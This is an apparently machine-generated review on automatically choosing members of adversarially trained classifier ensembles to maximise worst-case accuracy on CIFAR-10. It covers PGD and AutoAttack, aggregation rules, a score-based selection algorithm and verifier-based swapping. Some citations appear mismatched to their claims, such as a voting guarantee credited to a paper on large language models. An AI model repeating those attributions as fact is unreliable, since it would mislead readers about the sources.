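# Choosing ensemble members automatically from a pool of adversarially trained models to maximise worst-case accuracy

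## The selection problem and how worst-case accuracy is measured

An ensemble combines the outputs of several trained models into one prediction. If the models are classifiers trained to resist adversarial inputs (inputs altered slightly to cause a wrong answer), the ensemble can resist more of these inputs than any single member. How many more depends on which models it includes. An automatic selection algorithm searches a pool of already trained models for the combination with the highest accuracy under the worst alteration an attacker is allowed to make.

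### Adversarial inputs and robust accuracy

Most experiments on the question use small images, usually CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour pictures in ten classes. The attacker takes a picture that a network classifies correctly and shifts its pixels by amounts a person would hardly notice, until the network names another class. To turn this into a definite problem, researchers fix a perturbation set $\mathcal{B}$, which contains every change the attacker may make. The usual choice for CIFAR-10 lets each pixel value move by at most 8/255 of its range:

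$$\mathcal{B} = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255\}$$

A classifier $f$ is robust at an image $x$ with true label $y$ if $f(x+\delta)=y$ for every $\delta$ in $\mathcal{B}$. Its robust accuracy, or worst-case accuracy, is the share of images at which it is robust. Some papers instead use adversarial risk, which Deng and Mu define in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* as the expected worst loss within the perturbation set. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, adversarial risk is one minus robust accuracy.

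The size of the allowed perturbations affects which model looks best. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) re-ranked published defences at sizes other than the customary one, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places. So the ensemble with the highest worst-case accuracy at 8/255 may well not be the best at another size.

Adversarial training is the standard way to raise robust accuracy. At each step an attack alters the current training images so as to increase the network's loss $L$, and the network then learns to give the altered images $\tilde{x}$ their correct labels, often alongside the originals:

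$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,L(y, f_\theta(x)) + \rho\, L(y, f_\theta(\tilde{x}))\,\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights and $\rho$ sets how heavily the altered images count. Many variants change the loss, and two of them, TRADES and MART, appear in many pools. All of these methods reduce accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy) somewhat. *Strength in Numbers* (Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) reports a drop of about ten points on CIFAR-10.

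### PGD and AutoAttack

Nobody can try every $\delta$ in $\mathcal{B}$. An attack is a search for a single bad one, and the workhorse is PGD, projected gradient descent. It starts at the image or at a random point nearby, steps in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls the result back to the nearest allowed point whenever the step has left the perturbation set:

$$x^{(t+1)} = P\big(x^{(t)} + \eta\, \nabla_x L(y, f(x^{(t)}))\big)$$

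Here $\eta$ is the step size and $P$ is the projection that pulls the input back into the allowed set. Croce and Hein (2020) showed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that a poor choice of either $\eta$ or the loss $L$ can make PGD fail. A fixed step size can leave the search stuck at a mediocre point. In one form of gradient masking, the network gives the true class a probability so close to 1 that the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, and PGD stops moving even though adversarial inputs may exist.

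Croce and Hein's answer was AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks with every setting fixed in advance. APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with a step size that halves when progress stalls. Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same stepping scheme to push towards nine wrong classes in turn, with a loss that doesn't change when the network's outputs are rescaled. FAB searches for the smallest change that flips the prediction, again towards nine classes. Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes and keeps those that help, based only on the network's output scores. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. On 49 published models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy under attack than the original paper for all but one, and the drop exceeded ten points for 13.

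### Three aggregation rules and one optimisation problem

Write $f_i(x)_c$ for the score that member $i$ gives to class $c$, and $F_i(x)$ for the class with the highest score. There are three common rules for turning $k$ members into one prediction:

- Averaging: $g(x) = \arg\max_c \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(x)_c$. The scores can be probabilities or the raw outputs before conversion to probabilities, called logits. Summing gives the same class as averaging.
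- Majority vote: $g(x) = \arg\max_c \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}[F_i(x)=c]$, where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.
- Random draw: $g(x) = F_i(x)$ with probability $p_i$, drawn afresh for each prediction. This makes a randomised ensemble.

The rule for combining members' outputs can matter as much as the choice of members. Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, combined one TRADES, one MART and one plain PGD-trained network on CIFAR-10. With summed logits, the trio kept 51.9% robust accuracy under attack, less than TRADES or MART alone. On the images where the summed ensemble failed, TRADES was right 65.5% of the time and MART 66.8%, but the PGD-trained network was right only 48.8% of the time, and its confident errors moved the sum to the wrong class. With majority voting, the same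 three networks kept 57.4%. Some of that difference could come from the attacks, since a vote has no gradient and needs attacks designed for it. But another of their tests supports the explanation that the weaker network's confident errors hurt the sum. With five defences of nearly equal strength, the best summed trio they tried reached 57.9% and the best vote 59.17%, a much smaller difference.

The selection problem, in the form Devvrit and colleagues gave it, is to choose $k$ of $n$ models so that the ensemble $g_S$ built from the chosen set $S$ solves

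$$\max_{|S|=k}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \min_{\delta\in\mathcal{B}}\; \mathbb{1}\big[g_S(x+\delta)=y\big]$$

For a randomised ensemble, the indicator becomes $\sum_i p_i\,\mathbb{1}[F_i(x+\delta)=y]$, the probability of a correct prediction when the attacker must choose $\delta$ before a member is drawn. The selection problem then includes choosing the probabilities $p_i$ as well as the members.

The formula is slow to compute for two reasons. The outer maximum runs over $\binom{n}{k}$ sets, which is 35 for trios from seven models, 15,504 for five from twenty and over two million for five from fifty. The inner minimum needs a separate attack on each set, because the most harmful perturbation generally differs between ensembles. Scionis and colleagues counted up to 7,566 forward and backward passes for AutoAttack on the defences they tested. At that rate for each image, evaluating all 35 trios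 on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take roughly 2.6 billion passes, each through three networks. That is slow but conceivable. Choosing five models from twenty involves about 440 times as many sets, with five networks in each, which makes exhaustive search infeasible. Testing fewer images or using a weaker attack would reduce the computation, but either would make the scores less trustworthy.

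### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

If an attack finds a perturbation that changes the classifier's answer, the classifier is not robust at that image. If the attack finds nothing, the image may be safe or the search may have been poor. The measured robust accuracy (the share of images still correct after the attacks actually run) is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy on the same images. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that treating this bound as the true value confuses the failure of a heuristic search with a statement about every perturbation.

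The difference between the two numbers is the attack gap, and on small networks researchers can compute it exactly. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) does this for classifiers of handwritten digits. For an adversarially trained network with two hidden layers of 200 units, PGD found errors on 9.03% of test images, and the exact figure was 9.74%. The gap was almost ten percentage points for a small convolutional network that was trained with a certification method instead of on PGD inputs and tested at a much larger perturbation size. PGD found errors on 39.22% of images there, and the exact figure was 48.98%.

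A weak attack can overstate some models' accuracy much more than others', so it can distort selection. In Croce and Hein's tables, one CIFAR-10 network keeps 79.67% accuracy under APGD-CE alone but 40.22% under the full AutoAttack, while another, trained with TRADES, keeps 55.28% and 53.08%. An algorithm that scored candidates with APGD-CE would have picked the first, whose cross-entropy gradient was zero at almost every pixel. Scionis and colleagues argue more generally that a high score can come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and AutoAttack offers no way to tell which.

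Given enough time, a complete formal verifier either finds an adversarial input for each image or proves that none exists. Tjeng and colleagues translate the network into a mixed integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Most units in these networks are ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the solver can show that a unit's input keeps one sign over the whole perturbation set, the unit is linear there. Otherwise, the unit needs a 0-or-1 variable, and the solver may have to try both values. The worst-case running time of any complete verifier grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

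Adversarially trained networks are hard to verify. Tjeng and colleagues compared two networks of identical architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs each. The one trained for certification left about 121 units undecided per image and took 3.5 seconds, while the adversarially trained one left about 546 undecided and took 136 seconds. Because of a time limit on each image, they could only place the adversarially trained network's error between 4.21% and 7.21%. Incomplete verifiers are faster because they use an enlarged set of possible outputs, but they fail to certify some images that are safe. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes that this is a particular problem for PGD-trained networks.

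Verification tools have improved a lot since 2017. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give results for a seven-layer convolutional network on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier certified 35.49% and left 1.34% unresolved, so the true robust accuracy lies between 35.49% and 36.83%, which is close to an exact figure. But that network was trained for certification, and its clean accuracy is only 57.19%, lower than the 59.53% that the strongest CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's 2020 evaluation kept under AutoAttack at the same perturbation size. Verifiers mostly cannot settle the networks one would most like to have in a pool, and an ensemble is harder still to verify because it puts the undecided units of all its members into one problem.

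*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that accuracy under AutoAttack can never be lower than certified accuracy, and the true worst-case accuracy lies between them. The gap can be small. One digit classifier in Croce and Hein's evaluation had 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack and a proven lower bound of 93.32%. For most adversarially trained CIFAR-10 ensembles, only the upper bound is known.

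### A toy pool of four models

This example ignores measurement and assumes complete knowledge of how a pool of four models, A, B, C and D, behaves on ten inputs. There are two classes, so a majority vote of three models is wrong whenever two of them are wrong. For each input, the table lists the largest groups of models that a single allowed perturbation can fool together. Semicolons separate groups that need different perturbations.

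| Input | Fooled by one perturbation |
|---|---|
| 1 | A and B |
| 2 | A and B |
| 3 | A and B; D alone |
| 4 | A alone; D alone |
| 5 | B and C |
| 6 | C alone |
| 7 | C alone; D alone |
| 8 | C and D |
| 9 | D alone |
| 10 | none |

A, B and C each fail on four inputs and have a robust accuracy of 60%. D fails on five and has 50%. Picking the three best models gives A, B and C. A majority vote fails on an input exactly when some one perturbation fools two of its members:

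| Trio | Inputs lost | Robust accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 60% |
| A, B, D | 1, 2, 3 | 70% |
| B, C, D | 5, 8 | 80% |
| A, C, D | 8 | 90% |

The three models that are best individually form the worst trio, which does no better than any one of its members. The best trio includes the weakest model in the pool. On input 4, for example, the attacker can fool either A or D but not both at once, so the other two members outvote the error.

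We cannot tell any of this from the individual models' records. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the guarantee that a vote among an odd number of members is robust on every input where more than half of them are. In the table, this guarantee covers six out of ten inputs for each of the four trios. The difference between 60% and 90% depends entirely on which errors one perturbation can cause at the same time.

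The ranking also may not hold under a combination rule other than voting. If one of A, C and D is drawn at random with equal probability, the expected accuracy under the worst perturbation is about 67%, because fooling one member now lowers the chance of a correct answer by a third on nearly every input. The table does not contain enough information to calculate accuracy under averaging, because one very confident wrong member can outweigh two hesitant correct ones, as the PGD-trained network did in the trio with TRADES and MART.

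Joint errors of this kind are cases of transfer, where an adversarial input made for one model also fools another. To look for signs of transfer, Devvrit and colleagues measured the angle between the perturbations that the same attack produces for two networks. For networks trained by the same method, the average cosine (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was between 0.48 and 0.51 in four of the five methods and 0.24 in the fifth, plain PGD training. For networks trained by different methods, it was between 0.20 and 0.44. A pool with varied training losses therefore probably offers more trios like A, C and D, but the angle is an indirect measure. It compares the perturbations found for each network separately, whereas a vote fails if any perturbation in the set fools two members, even one that neither search found. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, add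 that inputs on which members disagree tend to lie close to the ensemble's decision boundary, so changing the members is most likely to affect the results on those inputs.

### Averaging adversarially trained networks, 2018 to 2025

In 2018, Grefenstette and colleagues proposed averaging the predicted probabilities of several networks and adversarially training the average as if it were a single model. On CIFAR-10, under a 500-step PGD attack, two networks trained this way had 52% accuracy, compared with 47% for two networks adversarially trained separately and then averaged, 44% for one adversarially trained network, and 2% for two averaged networks without adversarial training.

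Selecting from a pool corresponds to the 47% result, because the pool's members are already trained. The gain of three points is modest, and a single wider network with about as many parameters as the pair also reached 47%. The authors concluded that the benefit comes from training the ensemble jointly. But their two separate networks differed only in their random starting weights, sharing an architecture and a loss, and were not selected from a pool. Devvrit and colleagues later summed the logits of three networks of the same kind and saw gains of the same order, from 54.08% to 56.4% for TRADES and from 54.86% to 55.7% for MART.

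The joint training also produced a real counterpart to model D. Under the strongest attack in the study, the four members of one ensemble had individual accuracies of 34.4%, 43.9%, 38.7% and 23.7%, while the full ensemble reached 49.7%. A filter on individual robustness would have removed the fourth member.

In 2023, Deng and Mu offered a theory of why two networks should beat one. They considered ambiguous pairs, which are two examples that lie close together but belong to different classes. Adversarial training flattens the loss around each example, so a network that classifies one of the pair correctly tends to misclassify the other. Their theorem assumes that the curvature of the loss is bounded and that, with probability at least 42.5%, a network is right about one example with a fairly high score and wrong about the other with a lower one. Under these and some further conditions on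 the weights, combining two networks by the average or the maximum of their outputs gives a lower expected error on ambiguous pairs than one network, roughly because the higher scores for right answers outweigh the lower scores for wrong ones.

The result is narrower than the selection problem. It covers two multilayer perceptrons, which are simpler than the convolutional networks in actual pools, and it considers error on the ambiguous pairs without taking a minimum over perturbations. It also compares expectations over networks of a given class, so it supports having a second network but doesn't show which one to choose.

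By 2025 Huang, Su and colleagues, in *AUTE*, could report what happens when people simply put adversarial training and ensembling together. Several adversarially trained networks did resist attack better than one. Size alone bought little, though: ensembles of small TRADES networks on CIFAR-10 kept 48.7% under AutoAttack with three members, 49.9% with five and 50.7% with eight. Their own method, which trains each member to match the combined output of the others on selected inputs and to unlearn overconfident answers, went from 53.5% to 56.4%. (With eight members, 100-step PGD brought it down to 55.6%, so the PGD figure is the tighter bound there.)

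More surprisingly, extra loss terms that push members to differ, which earlier work had recommended for ensembles trained on ordinary images, sometimes lowered robustness. In a three-member ensemble trained with the unlearning part of their method, adding one such term, ADP, lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.0% to 44.6%. This drop would fit a mechanism Deng and Mu suggest, in which ADP makes each network good at some classes and discourages overlap, so too few members may be competent on a given image to correct an error.

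## Scoring every trio from seven models on shared adversarial examples

Loss terms such as ADP are used during training to try to make ensemble members differ. Another approach is to pick already trained networks that differ in useful ways. Devvrit and colleagues tried this in 2020 with seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. They wanted to find the three whose majority vote would be most accurate under attack, without attacking all 35 possible trios.

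### The pool and the algorithm

Each of the seven networks was trained with a different method. The last column gives each network's individual accuracy under the study's version of AutoAttack.

| Network | Main change to plain adversarial training | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | none | 46.94% |
| ATES | attacks get harder as training goes on | 53.93% |
| TRADES | a loss that balances clean accuracy against stable predictions | 54.08% |
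| PGD+HE | features and weights rescaled to a fixed length | 54.59% |
| TRADES+SAT | labels adjusted using the network's own predictions | 54.65% |
| MART | more weight on images the network gets wrong | 54.86% |
| TRADES-AWP | perturbs the weights as well as the images | 57.60% |

The attacks could move each pixel by at most 0.03 of its range, or 7.65/255, slightly less than the usual 8/255. To save time, the evaluation used only the two PGD-style parts of AutoAttack. On a sample of 1,000 images, the other two parts had broken just one more.

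The selection algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw $r$ images at random and divide them evenly among the $n$ networks in the pool.
2. Attack each image through the one network it went to. This gives a single altered image $x'_j$ for each original.
3. Run all $n$ networks on all $r$ altered images and record which answers are right.
4. For each set $S$ of $k$ networks, count the altered images that at least half of its members classify correctly, and choose the set with the highest count.

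The score of a set is therefore

$$s(S) = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \mathbb{1}\Big[\,\big|\{i \in S : F_i(x'_j) = y_j\}\big| \ge \lceil k/2 \rceil\,\Big]$$

For a trio, the threshold is two correct members. If the three members predict three different classes, the ensemble picks one at random, and the score counts the image as a failure even though the pick would be right one time in three. For an even $k$, the threshold would count a tie as a success.

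The third step scores each trio by counting from the record of right and wrong answers on the shared images, so no ensemble needs to be attacked. With about 4,500 images and 35 trios, attacking every trio would have taken about 157,500 attacks, each through three networks at once.

The method needs about $r$ attacks, or 4,500, because it attacks each image once, through one network, in both the paper's description and its pseudocode. The paper instead gives the number of attacks as $r \times n$, which would be 31,500. The third step needs $r \times n$ classifications, but classifying an image takes far less time than attacking one.

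The number of attacks also doesn't grow with the number of candidate sets. Choosing five networks from twenty would still take 4,500 attacks, even with 15,504 sets to score. For pools so large that even scoring every set is slow, Devvrit and colleagues suggest searching with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the best-scoring sets. They didn't need it for 35 trios.

### Joint errors that the score can miss

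A vote of three fails when one perturbation fools two members, but the algorithm never searches for a perturbation that fools two at once. A shared weakness affects the score only if an attack on one network happens to fool the second, and only on images that the algorithm attacked through a network with that weakness.

The toy pool of A, B, C and D from the previous section shows how much this can matter. Suppose first that transfer is perfect, so that an attack on A always finds the perturbation that fools both A and B if there is one. Each input goes to one of the four models at random, so a weakness shared by two models shows up half the time. The expected scores compare with the true robust accuracies as follows:

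| Trio | True robust accuracy | Expected score, perfect transfer | Score, no transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| A, B, D | 70% | 85% | 100% |
| B, C, D | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| A, C, D | 90% | 95% | 100% |

When attacks transfer perfectly, the score ranks the trios correctly but makes the gaps between them half as large as they should be. If each attack fools only the model it targets, all four trios get the maximum score, which makes the score useless for ranking them. Transfer in real pools falls between these two extremes.

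The strongest attack on a single network is therefore not necessarily the best choice for the second step. FAB, for example, changes an image as little as possible, so the result lies just beyond one network's decision boundary and may well not fool any other network.

The gaps between trios' scores also shrink as the pool grows. With perfect transfer, a weakness shared by exactly two networks appears on two sevenths of the affected images in a pool of seven, but on only one fortieth in a pool of eighty. The sampling noise stays about the same, so it eventually obscures the gaps.

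Attacking every image through every network would fix this part of the problem. It would take the $r \times n$ attacks that the paper mentions, and a trio would earn a point only if its vote was correct on all $n$ versions of the image. For seven networks, that is 31,500 single-network attacks, a fifth of the number of ensemble attacks in an exhaustive search. This method would still miss perturbations that no single-network attack finds, but a formal verifier can search for those directly.

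### How well the score ranked the 35 trios

To check their shortcut, Devvrit and colleagues attacked all 35 trios with two strong attacks designed for voting ensembles, one built on AutoAttack and the other on FAB. They used Kendall's tau to compare the resulting ranking with the ranking by score. Tau is the share of pairs of trios that the two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

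Averaged over three random draws of images, tau was 0.53 for the AutoAttack version and 0.50 for the FAB version. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.53 means the score ordered about 455 of the 595 pairs of trios correctly and 140 wrongly.

The ranking was mediocre overall but did well at the top. In all three runs, the trio with the highest measured accuracy was among the three with the highest scores. With a random ranking, this would happen in about 9% of runs. But the three runs used the same networks and probably many of the same images, so they are much weaker evidence than successes on three different pools would be.

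The algorithm cut the 35 candidate trios to three, and someone still had to attack those three properly to find the best one, although the paper presents the algorithm as selecting the best three models automatically. Used this way, the method would take 4,500 attacks on single networks and 13,500 on ensembles, which is still about a tenth of the work of an exhaustive search.

The paper lists five of the best trios:

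| Trio | AutoAttack version | FAB version |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, TRADES-AWP, PGD+HE | 59.84% | 61.57% |
| TRADES-AWP, TRADES+SAT, PGD+HE | 59.78% | 61.42% |
| PGD, ATES, TRADES-AWP | 59.42% | 60.86% |
| PGD, TRADES+SAT, PGD+HE | 59.20% | 60.97% |
| ATES, TRADES+SAT, PGD+HE | 59.17% | 60.89% |

The best trio reached 59.84% accuracy, 2.24 points above TRADES-AWP alone (57.6%), with about three times the computation per prediction. The gain was larger without TRADES-AWP, when no single network stood out. The best trio then reached 59.2%, 4.34 points above MART, the best single network, at 54.86%.

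The winning trio includes the weakest network in the pool, the PGD-trained one, much as the best trio in the toy example included its weakest member. In the second row of the table, TRADES+SAT replaces that network. It is nearly eight points stronger on its own, yet the trio's accuracy changes by only 0.06 points. The experiment therefore shows that including the weak network did no harm, but not that the trio needs it. Choosing the three networks with the best individual results would have given TRADES-AWP, MART and TRADES+SAT. That trio isn't among the five in the table, none of which includes MART or TRADES.

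The five trios score within 0.67 points of one another, and the order of the last three differs between the two attacks. These gaps are small enough that sampling error alone could change the ranking.

The paper may have used some of the same images to rank the trios and to test them. It calls the selection images "test/validation points" in one place and test points in another, and it describes no separate set kept for the final test. If all the images came from the 10,000 in the CIFAR-10 test set, about 45% of the images used to measure the final accuracies had also helped to rank the trios. This overlap could raise the agreement between the two rankings, because an image that is unusually hard for one network affects both. The overlap matters less for the 59.84%, which is the highest result from attacking all 35 trios, but the maximum of 35 noisy measurements tends to be too high.

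### How a weak network can earn its place

In some smaller comparisons, the study changes one member at a time. Under the AutoAttack version, a vote of three TRADES networks trained from different random starting weights had 54.9% accuracy. Replacing one of them with the much weaker PGD-trained network raised accuracy to 56.03%, and replacing another with MART raised it to 57.32%.

The authors attribute these gains to differences between training losses, citing the angles between the networks' perturbations as support. The average cosine between the PGD-trained network's perturbations and those of TRADES, MART, TRADES-AWP or PGD+HE was only 0.20 to 0.21, compared with 0.435 between TRADES and TRADES-AWP. The winning trio has an average pairwise cosine of about 0.23. Of the ten trios that can be formed from these five methods, only TRADES, PGD and PGD+HE has a lower average, by less than 0.01.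 The selection algorithm doesn't use the angles, so this is a separate sign that diversity played a part. The angles may also explain why MART did badly, since its cosine with TRADES-AWP was 0.36.

But the training loss can't be the whole explanation, because even two PGD-trained networks that differed only in their starting weights had a cosine of just 0.24. PGD-trained networks also gained the most from voting with each other. Based on the lowest result from each set of attacks, three of them scored 49.1% individually and 54.15% as a vote. That is a gain of five points, compared with about three each for TRADES and MART. Perhaps the PGD-trained network was useful because its errors vary a lot between training runs, in which case training more copies of it might add diversity with no more effort than adding a new loss. However, the attacks on votes differ from those on single networks, so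 some of each gain may be attack gap.

Changing a parameter within one method had a much smaller effect. TRADES has a parameter that sets how strongly it favours robustness over clean accuracy. In trios of two standard TRADES networks and a third trained with a lower value, the vote's accuracy rose from 56.89% to 57.55% as that value fell, even though the third network became about three points weaker on its own. Three standard networks scored 57.14%.

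*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) calculates how much more robust a vote could ideally be than its individual members. If three members are each robust on 50 of 100 inputs, and exactly two of them are robust on each of 75 inputs, the vote is robust on 75%. The same arithmetic for the winning trio gives half the sum of its members' accuracies, or about 79.6%. The vote withstood the actual attacks on only 59.84% of the images, so at least two members can have been robust together on at most that share, far below the ideal. In the paper's first experiments, which used networks trained for certification, such gains were also hard to get on realistic data.

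Choosing at random among similar networks also adds little robustness. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) reports on randomised ensembles of up to eight small CIFAR-10 networks, all adversarially trained in the same way and each about 62% robust to a different kind of perturbation. Using all eight increased robustness by less than three percentage points.

### Attacks fitted to a majority vote

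A majority vote provides no useful gradient for an attack, because small changes to the image don't alter any member's vote until one flips. Earlier researchers therefore attacked the sum of the members' logits and then checked whether the resulting image also fooled the vote. When Devvrit and colleagues ran AutoAttack this way on the trio of PGD, MART and TRADES networks, the majority vote was still 65.22% accurate.

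The sum is a poor substitute for the majority vote here because the PGD-trained network makes confident errors. When those errors shift the sum to the wrong class, the attack counts as a success even though the other two members still outvote the PGD-trained network.

Their alternative targets one member at a time. Before each step, the attack runs all the members on the current image and stops if the vote is already wrong. Otherwise, it takes a small step against whichever still-correct member gives the true class the lowest probability. It then pulls the image back into the perturbation set and repeats, so the target can change from step to step. The step can come from PGD, FAB or AutoAttack. With AutoAttack, this rule brought the same trio's accuracy down to 57.32%, almost eight points lower.

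| Trio | AutoAttack on summed logits | AutoAttack on the weakest correct member | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three TRADES | 58.85% | 54.90% | 3.95 |
| Two TRADES, one PGD | 64.95% | 56.03% | 8.92 |
| PGD, MART, TRADES | 65.22% | 57.32% | 7.90 |

The summed-logit attack overstates the accuracy of the mixed trios by about twice as much as that of the all-TRADES trio. Mixing three methods beats using three TRADES models by 6.4 points under this attack, but by only 2.4 under the stronger one. Selecting members with the weaker attack would therefore overstate the benefit of diversity.

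Using the weaker attack can also change which trio ranks first. Among eight hand-picked trios, the one with two MART networks and one PGD-trained network had the highest accuracy under PGD on the summed logits, at 65.28%. When each trio was scored by its lowest result from five attacks, this one fell to fourth, at 57.69%, and the trio of PGD, MART and TRADES networks came first, at 59.63%.

Even the 57.32% is only an upper bound, because the attack is greedy and a step against one member may undo progress against another. The authors also attacked two members at once by summing the losses of each pair in turn, which is the most direct way to look for the joint errors that defeat a vote. This left 60.59% accuracy, the lowest of the three pair results, but they used only one fairly basic search. AutoAttack's convention counts an image as broken if any attack succeeds. Applying that convention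 to the three pair attacks, or to all the attacks in the study, could only have given the same or lower accuracies.

RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted class, left accuracy at 62.57% on about 2,500 images. That is below the result of AutoAttack on summed logits but about five points above the 57.32% from the attack on the weakest correct member. If gradient masking had been hiding many more errors from that stronger attack, RayS might have pushed accuracy below 57.32%, since it doesn't use gradients.

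### Is voting really better than averaging?

The case for voting in the 2020 study rests largely on the PGD, MART and TRADES trio, which kept 51.9% accuracy under attack with summed logits and 57.32% with a vote (the paper's prose gives 57.4%). But the two ensembles faced different attacks. Summed logits have an ordinary gradient, so AutoAttack works on them directly, while the vote was tested with a new attack by the same authors. If that attack missed more adversarial examples than AutoAttack did, part of the vote's lead comes from the weaker attack.

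Yu, Gao and Xu (2022), in *MORA*, give an idea of how large this effect can be. MORA is an attack that replaces each hard vote with a steep but smooth function. It then concentrates on the members that are still right, giving the most weight to those whose change would most affect the ensemble's output. The authors tried it on ensembles trained with DVERGE, a method in which members train on adversarial inputs made for one another, combined with adversarial training. These are the results for three members, with the same pixel limit of 0.03:

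| Aggregation rule | PGD | AutoAttack | MORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 55.35% | 39.97% | 38.24% |
| Summed logits | 44.69% | 42.70% | 42.63% |

The vote beat summed logits by almost 11 points under PGD but trailed by more than four under MORA. Adding members lowered the accuracy of both rules under MORA. Going from five members to eight, the vote fell from 36.01% to 34.03% and summed logits fell from 40.87% to 39.43%.

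Unlike the 2020 pool, these ensembles consist of small networks trained together by one method, and probably none of them differs from the rest as much as the PGD-trained network did. When members are uneven, a vote still has the advantage that one confident error cannot decide the outcome. For members of nearly equal strength, the 2020 evidence for voting was weaker. The best vote led the best of 20 summed trios by only 1.3 points. MORA lowered the DVERGE vote by 1.7 points beyond AutoAttack, and a similar drop would erase that lead. A selection algorithm would ideally score both rules. Scoring summed logits requires storing each network's logits as well as the right-or-wrong records from the third step, but this takes only extra memory.

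### The result beside the RobustBench leaderboard

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) introduced a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on every entry and also records any lower accuracy found by another attack. Its rules exclude classifiers whose gradient is zero nearly everywhere, such as a hard majority vote, and those with random components, such as a randomised ensemble, because standard attacks can't test them reliably. The ensembles on the leaderboard therefore combine their members' outputs in smoother ways.

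These were some of the CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench in April 2026, at 8/255:

| Entry | Clean accuracy | Lowest known accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best single network | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| MixedNUTS (two networks) | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| Adaptive smoothing (two networks and a mixing network) | 95.23% | 68.06% |
| Best network trained only on the original images | 86.10% | 58.09% |
| Ensemble of three networks from 2020 | 86.04% | 51.56% |

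*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 robust models in this part of the leaderboard, all published between 2018 and 2024, so the top of the list was probably much the same in 2025.

The 59.84% from 2020 doesn't belong in this table, because the study used a smaller perturbation limit and only part of AutoAttack. For the six pool methods with a comparable leaderboard entry, the study's accuracies are 0.9 to 3.2 points higher than the leaderboard's, though differences in training may also explain some of that gap. The paper claimed the best result without additional training data by comparing its trio with the leading public model of the time, a TRADES-AWP network with 56.17%. That comparison overstates the gain at 3.67 points. TRADES-AWP kept 57.6% in the study's own tests, so the like-for-like gain is the 2.24 points given above.

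Progress since 2020 has come mainly from larger networks and more training data. The leading network, which is about 14 points ahead of the 2020 trio, is much larger and was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. Among networks trained only on the original CIFAR-10 images, the best has 58.09% robust accuracy, so the trio would still be roughly competitive in that group.

The two-network ensembles near the top are instead meant to recover clean accuracy. They pair a robust network with an accurate one that isn't robust, and lose some robustness as a result. The same pattern holds on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, where RobustBench lists MixedNUTS with 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy, and the best single network with 75.22% and 42.66%.

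Nobody seems to have published the same search over today's strongest public networks. By 2021, Croce and colleagues offered more than 80 robust networks for download, enough for over 82,000 trios. The shared images would make these trios easy to score, but each network would be the target on only about 56 of 4,500 images. Attacking every image through every network would take 360,000 attacks, far fewer than the 370 million that an exhaustive search would need. It is hard to guess how much a good trio would gain. The next three networks of different design or size behind the leader score 71.59%, 71.07% and 70.69%, trailing it by a margin similar to the one between TRADES-AWP and the rest of the 2020 pool. But all four were trained on large numbers of synthetic images, and they may share more of their errors than the seven older networks did.

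Such a search would also need to measure small differences carefully. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a shortened AutoAttack on a quarter of the test images and got accuracies about half a point above the leaderboard's. According to the paper, this doesn't affect comparisons between models tested in the same way, which is reasonable for single networks several points apart. But the five best trios of 2020 spanned only 0.67 points, so a small error that differed between trios could change the winner.

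AutoAttack has ranked the wrong network first on the leaderboard itself. MeanSparse modifies a trained network by adding an operation that suppresses small variations in its internal features. Applied to the leading CIFAR-10 network, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, the highest on the list. An attack that replaced the added operation with a smooth approximation when computing gradients lowered that to 73.10%, below the unmodified network. On CIFAR-100, the same kind of attack lowered accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25%, compared with 42.66% for the network without MeanSparse.

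## Swapping members with a formal verifier that finds joint errors

Devvrit and colleagues' score for each trio counts a shared weakness only if an attack on one network happens to fool another. A formal verifier can search directly for perturbations that fool two networks at once. In *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*, Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022) used such searches to find the ensemble member that most often fails together with the others and swap it for another network from the pool. They tested this procedure on very small networks without adversarial training, so their figures don't carry over to pools of adversarially trained models.

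### Mutual errors and uniqueness scores

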